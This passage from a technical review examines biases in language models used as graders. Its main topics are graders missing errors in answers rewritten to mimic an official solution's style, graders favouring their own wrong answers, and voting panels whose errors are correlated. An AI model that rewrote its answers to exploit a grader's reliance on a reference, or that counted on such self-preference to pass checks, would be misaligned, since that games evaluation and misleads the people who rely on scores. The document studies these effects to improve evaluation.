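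The mathematical test is more convincing because the official solutions came from olympiads and the researchers could check whether a grader found a known error. They took flawed solutions in which the grader had located the error and rewrote them in the style of the official solution, with phrases like "let x be" and "therefore". GPT-4o-mini then missed the error in 55% of cases, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. The miss rate of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 8% to 32%. When the rewrites instead exploited graders' tendency to fixate on the official solution, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, missed the error in 47% of cases, up from 11%.

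Rubrics caused similar but smaller problems. They lowered graders' accuracy by up to 2.2 points on answers rewritten to exploit the rubrics, and graders tended to give similar scores on criteria that should have been independent. Graders also struggled with long lists of criteria. When they checked everything at once, they never reported more than about 15 faults in role-playing dialogues that contained up to 20. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the graders then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

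The paper concludes that reasoning models are more vulnerable to these biases. The results on the 12 tasks mostly support this. When given references, the reasoning graders lost 1.0 to 4.5 points on rewritten answers, while the others lost 0.2 to 1.7. The olympiad test is less clear, because the grader most easily fooled by style was GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model. The 12-task results still fit Lee and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rely more on the key. Relying on the key helps when the task is to follow it, but makes grading less accurate when a bad answer imitates it.

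### Why the two swap experiments differ

The two papers seem to disagree partly because they define success differently. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows the key, even when the key is false, while Ma, Wang and colleagues count it as right if it is true. With a false key, any verdict that is right by one standard is wrong by the other, so GPT-5's 95.3% on SciQ would be 4.7% by the second standard. GPT-4o would score about 50% by either.

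This doesn't explain why GPT-4o rejected false answers that matched the key, while the tool-call graders often accepted them. The wording of the prompts should have had the opposite effect, because Lee and colleagues' prompt defined correctness by the key, while the tool-call prompt asked whether the value was correct given the user's question.

Reasoning doesn't explain the difference either. Ma, Wang and colleagues ran their swap test with reasoning turned off, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the graders without reasoning were the ones that went against the key. Results differed even within the Qwen3 line. Without reasoning, the 4- and 30-billion-parameter versions rejected more than 80% of the false SciQ answers that matched the key, while the 8-billion version followed the swapped tool-call references.

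How reasoning affects a grader's tendency to follow a wrong tool-call reference is still unknown. With the original references and the full history, turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC slightly, from 96.0 to 94.7, whereas without a reference, reasoning raised the AUROC from 85.5 to 90.3. Reasoning may have led the grader to reject some correct references, in which case it might also lead the grader to reject some false ones.

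The strength of the grader's belief is a better explanation. A model has learned from many texts that plants absorb carbon dioxide, but it can't have learned the ID of a particular rental car. Differences within each experiment also support this explanation. Lee and colleagues' graders followed the key more when it was plausible or when the fact changed quickly, and the tool-call graders resisted most on FinTrace, where they had rarely accepted the wrong values to begin with.

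But belief can't be the only factor, because any of these models should know that 5 in the afternoon is 17:00. The form of the reference may also matter. Lee and colleagues' keys were bare names or terms, while the tool-call references were sentences that gave a source, and the swapped ones kept it. A false statement with a reason attached may be more persuasive than a false name. Researchers could test this by giving the same graders false SciQ keys with and without a made-up justification.

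A grader that often overrides the answer key protects a benchmark from faulty keys less than it might seem to. GPT-4o usually rejected answers that matched a false SciQ key, but it also failed 85.5% of the true answers, not far below GPT-5's 91.8%, so the better candidate loses most of its points on these questions with either grader.

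## Separating self-preference from plain error on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure self-preference most cleanly on questions with known answers. They withhold the answer key from the grader and use it afterwards to check which of the grader's votes were right. In asymmetric grading the grader has the key, so these results describe a different situation. But they also show how much apparent favouritism comes from not knowing the answer, which a correct key should mostly fix.

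### Earned and unearned votes

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and the MBPP+ set of Python tasks. The researchers could check every answer by matching the final result or running the code. Each grader saw only the question and two unlabelled answers, and replied with one letter to pick the better answer or declare a tie. It judged each pair in both orders.

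Their two main measures use only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right:

legitimate share = votes for the grader's own right answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for the grader's own wrong answers / all questions on which only the other model was right

The legitimate share is a limited measure of bias because it also depends on how often the grader is right. Suppose a grader votes for itself on all 100 questions. Its legitimate share is 90% if it is right on 90 of them and 50% if it is right on only 50. Its bias is the same in both cases, as the harmful rate of 100% shows.

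These are the results for mathematics, in percent, averaged over the seven opponents. The first column covers all 500 problems.

| Grader | Votes for its own answer | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 51.8 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.7 | 84.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 |
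| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.3 | 97.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 |

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, nearly always because those answers were correct. They also graded more accurately overall. The correlation between answering accuracy and grading accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for code.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more often. On the mathematics problems, this trend is clear for Qwen, but the Llama models stayed at around 30 to 40% whatever their size. On general knowledge, both model families show the trend, with Llama rising from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 73.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The code results show little pattern.

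The 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B is also based on very few questions, because the model seldom fails. The figure is an unweighted average of 100% against five weaker opponents and about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the opponents most likely to be right when Qwen is wrong.

The published tables also contain two figures that conflict under the definitions above. Against Microsoft's Phi-3.5, they list 100% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself as legitimate, which means that it never voted for its own wrong answer, but they also give it a harmful rate of 100%, which means that it always did. The researchers may have calculated the harmful rate from forced choices, with ties not allowed. If so, it overstates how often these graders would vote for their own mistakes when they could declare a tie.

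Even a high harmful rate does limited damage if the grader is rarely wrong. A grader that gets 5 of 100 questions wrong and prefers its own answer on 80% of those makes four bad judgments, while one that gets 40 wrong and prefers its own answer on half of those makes 20. But the strong grader's bad judgments all count against models that solved a question it couldn't, so they matter most when a benchmark compares models that are as good as the grader or better.

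### A baseline for graders that don't know the answer

The harmful rate still can't show that a grader favours itself, because a grader that doesn't know the answer may accept any plausible mistake. On a multiple-choice question, the other model may also have guessed the right letter and explained it poorly.

Roytburg and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the grader's preference for other models' wrong answers. They tested this control on nine datasets with 16 models and repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They had checkable answers for mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, but relied on other models' verdicts for summaries, translations and open-ended requests. None of their grading prompts contains an answer key. The code prompt mentions "provided test cases", but its template has fields only for the task and the two functions.

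They recorded the probability the grader assigned to each verdict, averaged over both orders of the two answers, instead of counting votes. Suppose a grader got three questions wrong that a rival answered correctly. For each, it first compares its own wrong answer with the rival's right one, and then compares a third model's wrong answer with the same right one.

| Question | Probability of backing its own wrong answer | Probability of backing the third model's wrong answer | Difference |
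|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The usual method would give a harmful rate of 60%. Subtracting the baseline leaves 5 points, so the measured effect falls by 55/60, or about 92%. If several other models failed the question, the researchers average the grader's votes for all of them.

The difference can also be negative. On general knowledge, Llama 3.2 3B backed its own wrong answers with a probability of 18.7% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 31.3%, a difference of −12.6 percentage points.

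### What 89.6% and 51% refer to

Roytburg and colleagues use the figure 89.6% in several incompatible ways. In the introduction of the conference version, they write that the grader's uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and in the conclusion they give the remaining 10.4% as the part that exceeds the baseline. In the abstract, they write that 51% of earlier examples stay statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if those examples contained nearly all the preference. In a lay summary for the conference, they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

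The main results table supports the introduction's use of 89.6% as the average fall in the measured effect, not as a share of all cases or of the surviving cases. The table has 54 rows, each for one grader on one dataset. The average percentage fall is 89.6% without the four rows on news summaries and 93.5% with them.

The 51% seems to be a share of rows rather than of individual examples, since 28 of the 54 rows, or 52%, have a significant excess. Chance alone would produce about three such rows, so this is good evidence that some self-preference exists, even though the baseline removes most of what earlier studies measured.

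The average fall makes the remaining preference look smaller than it is for the graders that matter most, mainly because it counts weak and strong graders equally. Falls of more than 100% also raise the average, but capping them at 100% would lower it only to about 85%. In the 28 significant rows, the average fall is 75%. Qwen2.5 72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured preference on mathematics, general knowledge and code. Its excess over the baseline was 20.0, 19.3 and 10.3 points respectively, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 failed problems.

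Within the Qwen line, the excess on general knowledge also grew steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. So in at least this case, Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more still holds after the correction.

### Is the remainder really self-preference?

Part of the excess could arise because the two models gave different wrong answers. To check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only comparisons in which both models had given the same wrong final answer. Averaged over mathematics, code and general knowledge, three of the 11 graders still preferred their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 12 and Qwen2.5 72B by 8. For the other eight, the difference was zero or negative.

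Those three graders must have been reacting to something other than the final answer, such as the reasoning or the wording. They may have been responding to quality, because a strong model's wrong answer may be better argued than a weak model's. When the researchers compared each grader with only the two models closest to it in accuracy, only Qwen2.5 72B's excess stayed clearly above zero, at 7.9 points with a standard error of 3.8. The paper concludes that the results hold whichever comparison models it uses, but this check suggests that part of the excess is a preference for better-argued wrong answers.

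The exact sizes are uncertain. The appendix gives Gemma 2 27B an average excess of −6.8 points when all comparison models are included, while the main table gives it a positive excess on each of the three datasets.

If a grader also favours other models from its own family, including them in the baseline would hide some of its self-preference. Removing them barely changed the results, so the effect doesn't seem large.

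### Reasoning before the verdict

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the grader had to compare two solutions and immediately reply with a single letter. When they let it reason first, the harmful rate fell for all five graders they tested on mathematics. The rate fell from 29.5% to 22.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5 7B.

They also tested models trained to reason at length, which mostly had even lower rates. For example, the rate for Qwen2.5 32B fell from 71.0% without reasoning to 56.2% with ordinary reasoning, and its long-reasoning counterpart's rate was 34.6%. The last difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the long-reasoning models are different models that wrote their own answers and failed different questions.

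Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary reasoning and got a less encouraging result. Each cell in the table gives the mathematics figure without reasoning and then with it. The first column comes from the original study and the other two from the repetition.

| Grader | Original harmful rate (%) | Repeated harmful rate (%) | Excess over the baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 → 22.8 | 32.9 → 16.2 | −4.7 → −7.3 |
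| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 → 21.2 | 21.4 → 29.4 | −3.8 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 → 19.3 | 49.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 45.9 | −2.8 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 → 56.2 | 49.1 → 46.6 | 12.4 → 8.3 |

The two studies disagree even without the baseline. For Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning halved the harmful rate in one and raised it by 10 points in the other. One study counts votes and the other averages probabilities, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

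Reasoning probably reduces self-preference more often than it increases it, with Qwen on mathematics as the main exception. Roytburg and colleagues are more cautious, and conclude that the evidence for reasoning is limited and inconsistent. In their tables, the raw harmful rate on general knowledge rose with reasoning for four of the five graders, but the excess over the baseline fell for all five. Across all three subjects, the excess fell in 11 of 15 cases. The comparison is rough because the number of failed questions differs between the runs with and without reasoning.

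### When no answer is certain

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so researchers need another way to judge which answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use "gold judgments", which are verdicts from other models. They measure self-preference as the score a grader gives its own answers minus the score the gold judgments give them. If a grader picks its own answer in 60% of pairs and the gold judgments favor it in 50%, the grader's self-preference is 10 points.

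In this design the researchers don't know the right answers either, so they used the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judgments. In Roytburg and colleagues' repetition, any two of these models agreed with a kappa of only 0.60 to 0.68. The design can mistake a grader's fair votes for its own answers for favouritism if the panel undervalues those answers, and it can miss real favouritism if the panel shares the grader's preferences.

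The measure also fails to separate ignorance from bias. Suppose a grader's answers are better in 30% of pairs and it votes at random. It will pick its own answer half the time and score 20 points of self-preference without favouring either side. If its answers were better in 80% of pairs, the same random voting would score −30. The measure will therefore tend to overstate self-preference in weak models and understate it in strong ones, even if the gold judgments are perfect.

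The baseline for ignorance corrects this second problem but not the first. With it, Roytburg and colleagues still found a significant excess of about 3 to 12 points in all six of their tests on translation and truthfulness. The same panel decided which answers were worse, so some of this excess may be disagreement with the panel rather than self-preference.

### Pairs of nearly equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compare only answers that seem equally good, so they don't need to establish which is better. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. The grader being tested compares each pair in both orders without seeing the scores, and a vote for itself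 counts only if it picks its own answer both times.

The baseline uses pairs of equally good answers written by two other models. The researchers name one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the grader picks it both times. Self-preference is the rate at which the grader picks its own answer minus this baseline rate. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked its own answer in 56.6% of pairs and the target in 34.1%, a difference of about 23 points.

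Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were near zero. The figures ranged from −23 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan. If these figures are right, self-preference isn't a general property of language models, and some strong graders mark themselves down.

The method assumes that the scores can identify equal quality, which is doubtful at such a fine scale. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than 0.25 on 52% of the answers, so they often disagreed on a single answer by more than the gap the method treats as negligible. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. The scores matched their groupings on whether a pair was equal in 79.8% of cases, which is decent for deliberately difficult pairs but still means disagreement on about one pair in five.

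Subtracting the baseline can't reliably remove preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues also claim that it does. Because either answer in a pair can be the target, a grader that always reaches a firm verdict will pick the target half the time, whatever its preferences. Suppose such a grader always prefers the longer answer, and its own answers are always the longest. It picks its own answer in 100% of pairs and the target in 50%, so it scores 50 points, even though it would treat an equally long answer from anyone else the same way. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that Claude prefers a style it doesn't write in.

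A score near zero doesn't always mean the grader is fair either. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer both times in 0.7% of pairs and the target in 0.7%. It almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so it was choosing by the answers' position. To catch such graders, the researchers separately test whether each model can pick the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart, and require it to succeed 80% of the time.

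For the models with a large bias, they replaced the overall scoring with five separate choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, which suggests that some of the bias comes from overall impressions. It doesn't show whether authorship or style creates those impressions.

### Current models and better human work

The graders in these experiments are well behind today's best models. The most relevant evidence on current models comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which included graphic design and planning research projects. People graded the six models' work by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees,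 and no model met it on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

Here the known answer is a human judgement of quality, which is harder to dispute than the verdict of a panel of models but less certain than a mathematical result. The finding is consistent with both self-preference and ignorance. Hong reports that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and a model that struggles with this may not notice when a person has done it better.

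All six models worked on Epoch AI's tasks, so the baseline for ignorance could be used here too, by having Fable 5.2 compare GPT-6.2 Astra's output with the same human work. If Fable chose Astra's weaker output over the human work as often as it chose its own, the problem would be poor judgement or a bias towards machine-written work, and switching to a grader from another company might not help.

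## Rubric grading: code tests and medical conversations

A rubric tells the grader what an answer must do, but the grader still has to decide whether each answer does it. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether a text contains commas. Others require the grader to work through code to see whether it returns the right number, or to judge whether advice to a patient is clear enough. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether graders still favour their own answers under all these kinds of criteria.

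### A ratio of two false-pass rates

For each grader, they took the criteria that its own answers failed and counted how often it wrongly marked them as met. They did the same for the answers of unrelated models, leaving out the grader's own family, and divided one rate by the other:

ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own answers / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

If a grader passes 30% of the criteria that its own outputs failed, and 10% and 20% of those that two unrelated models' outputs failed, the ratio is 30% divided by the 15% average, or 2. Using the rate for models from the grader's family as the numerator gives a measure of family preference.

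Dividing removes the effect of general leniency, because a grader that passes 80% of every model's failed criteria gets a ratio of 1. But it also caps the ratio for lenient graders. If the rate for unrelated models is 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if the grader passes every criterion its own outputs failed. A strict grader can get a high ratio from very small rates, since 2% against 1% gives the same ratio as 80% against 40%.

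### Twelve graders on three benchmarks

Twelve models served as both candidates and graders. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 unit tests, each giving an input and the expected output. Pombal and colleagues turned each test into a criterion and ran the code to get the true result. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, which no program can check.

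| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
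| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio's 95% interval lies above 1 for eight of the 12 graders. On IFEval, 11 ratios exceed 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are significantly above it, partly because a grader that passes nearly all unrelated models' failures can't have a ratio far above 1. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only 32 of its own failures. It passed 7 of them, and would have passed about 5 at its rate for unrelated models.

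Rubrics did reduce self-preference in one comparison. When the nine open models graded IFEval, they showed much stronger self-preference when comparing two answers at a time than when checking criteria. Giving each answer a single overall score worked about as well as checking criteria.

### What a ratio of 20 amounts to

Of the two rates behind GPT-5's ratio of 20, only the one for unrelated models is tiny, even though GPT-5 marked 97% of all the code tests correctly.

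| Grader on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 19.9 |

GPT-5 missed its own failures half as often as Maverick missed its own. GPT-5 stands out because it caught nearly all the failures of unrelated models. Measured as a difference, its self-preference is still the largest of the 12, but it is less than twice Maverick's instead of 15 times.

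The effect on a benchmark score is smaller still, because GPT-5 rarely fails. Its 128 false passes add about 2 percentage points to the share of tests it passes. An unrelated model that failed 1,000 tests would gain about a third of a point from the same grader. Two points can matter between models with similar scores, but the ratio would lead most readers to expect a larger effect.

The ratio also leaves out false fails, which are passed tests that the grader marked as failed. GPT-5's 3% error rate implies roughly 2,000 wrong verdicts, and about three quarters of them were false fails. If GPT-5 made this mistake less often with its own programs, it would favour itself in a way the ratio wouldn't reflect.

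The published interval for GPT-5, 16.57 to 24.58, is probably too narrow because it assumes the test results are independent. Each problem has 32 tests on average, and one bug can make a program fail many of them. The 337 failures could come from little more than ten programs, and a grader that misunderstands one program may wrongly mark all its failed tests as passed.

### Favouritism or a blind spot

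A strong model's few mistakes are likely to be subtle, and a subtle mistake would fool a grader no matter which model made it. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by the 12 graders' average accuracy in judging them, then recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 on programs that the graders judged correctly 50 to 70% of the time. It fell to 7.4 in the 70–80% group and to zero in the 80–90% group, which contains about a fifth of GPT-5's failed tests. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 1.1 and 2.0 in the two groups between 50 and 70%, neither clearly above 1, but 8.4 in the 40–50% group.

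They conclude that differences in ability don't fully explain self-preference. The control does show that average difficulty can't account for all of GPT-5's ratio. But the average includes graders as weak as Gemma 3 4B, which was right on only 46% of the tests, so a program can count as hard even when most strong graders detect the bug.

It also can't remove a bug that only the program's author overlooks. Suppose a problem asks for the longest run of increasing numbers, and GPT-5 wrongly counts equal neighbours as increasing. Its program then fails every test where this changes the answer. A grader that traced the code line by line would find the wrong output, but GPT-5 might instead check the program against the same misreading and pass it. GPT-5 would also pass the program if Claude had written it. But if the other 11 graders all caught the bug, the program would look easy to judge and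 GPT-5's verdict would look like favouritism.

The zero in the 80–90% group is evidence against the simplest form of favouritism, because a grader that always favoured its own work would also pass some of its easier failures. The evidence is weak, though, since that group may contain only two or three programs.

In a stricter check, the researchers kept only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still marked its own failures as passes 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. But two programs can fail the same test in different ways. One may crash, for example, while the other returns a plausible wrong number. A better comparison would use two programs that return the same wrong output on the same test, which researchers could find by running the code.

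Another approach is to keep the candidate fixed and change the grader. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is safer. Models from four families compared one another's answers in pairs. The usual measure of bias, how much more a grader favours its own family than other families, mostly reflected how good that family's answers were (a correlation of 0.95). It put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero. Comparing how much different graders favoured the same family's answers put both at 7.6 points, and showed that all four families favoured themselves, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

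Pombal and colleagues' ratios allow a small version of this comparison for the two OpenAI models. Multiplying each family ratio by the grader's rate for unrelated models gives the rate at which the grader passed tests that the related model had failed.

| Whose failed tests | Passed by GPT-5 | Passed by GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 22.4% | 19.9% |
| Unrelated models | 1.9% | 3.3% |

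GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B differ by only 8 points in how often they passed GPT-5's failed tests, whereas GPT-5's pass rates for its own failures and those of unrelated models differ by 36 points. GPT-oss-120B also passed GPT-5's failures more often than its own, which a preference for its own work can't explain. Shared blind spots, a preference for models in the same family, or subtle bugs could each explain it. The 22.4% is uncertain because another of the paper's tables implies about 7%. Claude Sonnet's pass rate for GPT-5's failed tests would help to separate the three explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

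Some evidence does suggest favouritism. The researchers asked the nine open models whether each answer was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't. But a program that follows a grader's usual approach is both easier for it to recognise and more likely to contain the errors it overlooks, so recognition needn't be the cause. GPT-5 and the Claude models weren't part of this test.

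### HealthBench, with a majority vote as the truth

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues treated the majority verdict of five models as correct. These were GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested. They also measured bias in points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. For each candidate, they subtracted the majority's score from the grader's score. They then subtracted the grader's average difference over all candidates to correct for its leniency.

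GPT-5 added 4.6 points to its own score, and Gemma 3 4B added 10.9 to its own. Gemma 3 4B also added 8.5 and 5.8 points to the scores of the two larger models in its family and took 12.5 away from GPT-5. The majority had scored Gemma 3 4B at 47.7 and GPT-5 at 71.2, so Gemma 3 4B's shifts would bring the two almost exactly level.

Only six of the 12 graders gave themselves significantly more points, although Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of graders favouring themselves. Four gave themselves significantly fewer, including GPT-oss-120B and the two larger Gemma models.

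The points and the ratio can give opposite results for the same grader. Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of 0.80 but gave itself 2.6 points. Its answers failed about 25,400 criteria, compared with an average of 17,800 for unrelated models, so it wrongly passed more criteria in its own answers even though it did so at a lower rate.

This vote, like the panel of models in *Beyond the Surface*, can make a grader's correct verdict on its own answer look like self-preference. It can also make a careful grader look too strict if most of the five models accept a wrong dose and the grader notices the error.

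The vote can also hide a grader's bias if models from the grader's own family take part. When the researchers excluded the grader's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67, while the Gemma and Qwen ratios barely changed. Excluding the family removes a grader's influence on the standard it is judged against, but not the errors that all the families share.

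*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives some idea of how common such errors are on HealthBench. It examines 12 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model, which is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Three language models that graded the same criteria gave the same wrong verdict as Jev in 32 of 36 cases, compared with about 10 if the errors had been independent. The physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 criteria, so a majority vote of these graders would have overruled a clear medical consensus.

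Confident errors are the worst case. The language models repeated 55.8% of Jev's 92 HealthBench errors, compared with 27.5% expected. They also repeated 16 of the 36 confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, where about 9 were expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does not establish the cause. The models may share gaps from training, or the physicians may have applied conventions that the written criteria omit.

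Physicians also disagree with each other in about 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), and this limits how closely any grader can match them.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in answers to HealthBench questions. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged that 80.3% could change a diagnosis or treatment. But with each of three graders, answers most often got the same score with and without the error. The chance that the original answer scored higher, counting ties as half, was only about 60%.

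Changing the grader does little here, because the gap is in the rubric. Criteria written for the question did better than general ones, but only if they included the fact the error had altered. In a separate test on medical questions, specific criteria also narrowed the differences between strong and weak graders, since a grader that can check a stated fact relies less on its own knowledge.

### Ranking medical answers with and without a rubric

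In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then graded all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden, scoring them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking them from best to worst.

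Their main measure keeps the answer fixed:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

If the other graders place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is 2 positions. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

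On 100 of the questions, the graders also ranked the answers without any criteria, and the average bias was 1.26. The experiment is too narrow to support Ansari and colleagues' conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, because all five criteria are general. The grader has to judge an answer's accuracy without being told any fact it should contain, so the rubric gives it almost no privileged information. The graders were also free to ignore their own rubric scores when ranking. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, but still ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

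Showing the authors' names on 200 questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so the graders were reacting mainly to the answers. They may favour their own style, or they may apply the same medical judgements as when they wrote the answer. If Sol rates one drug as the best first treatment, it will recommend that drug when answering and reward the recommendation when grading. Whether this is a blind spot or good judgement depends on whether Sol is right, and the physician review that could settle it is unfinished. The baseline for ignorance that Roytburg and colleagues used would help only where someone can first establish which answers are wrong.

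### Several graders voting

In a panel of five, one biased vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each family, with GPT-5 representing OpenAI on the code tests, and calculated the panel's ratio for each member's answers.

| Member | Own ratio on LiveCodeBench | Panel's ratio for its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
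| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The drop for GPT-5 is large, but the panel still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues treat this as self-preference that survives voting. Much of it probably has another cause, because at least two graders from other companies had to make the same mistake each time the panel passed a failure. The low ratios for Maverick and Gemma also suggest another cause. There is no reason to expect a panel to be biased against its own members, so these two models' bugs were probably easier to see. On IFEval, voting lowered most ratios slightly, but none of the changes was significant.

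The paper also attributes panels' lower self-preference mainly to accurate graders. The regression behind this claim predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's ratio, and it links higher accuracy to higher ratios. It therefore doesn't show which panels work best.

Panels of language models contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

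effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, while independent voters were predicted to reach about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Juries in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* never significantly beat the best single grader either. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 grader configurations together outperformed every individual one, although they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding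 a model from a new family helped more than adding another version of a model already on the panel.

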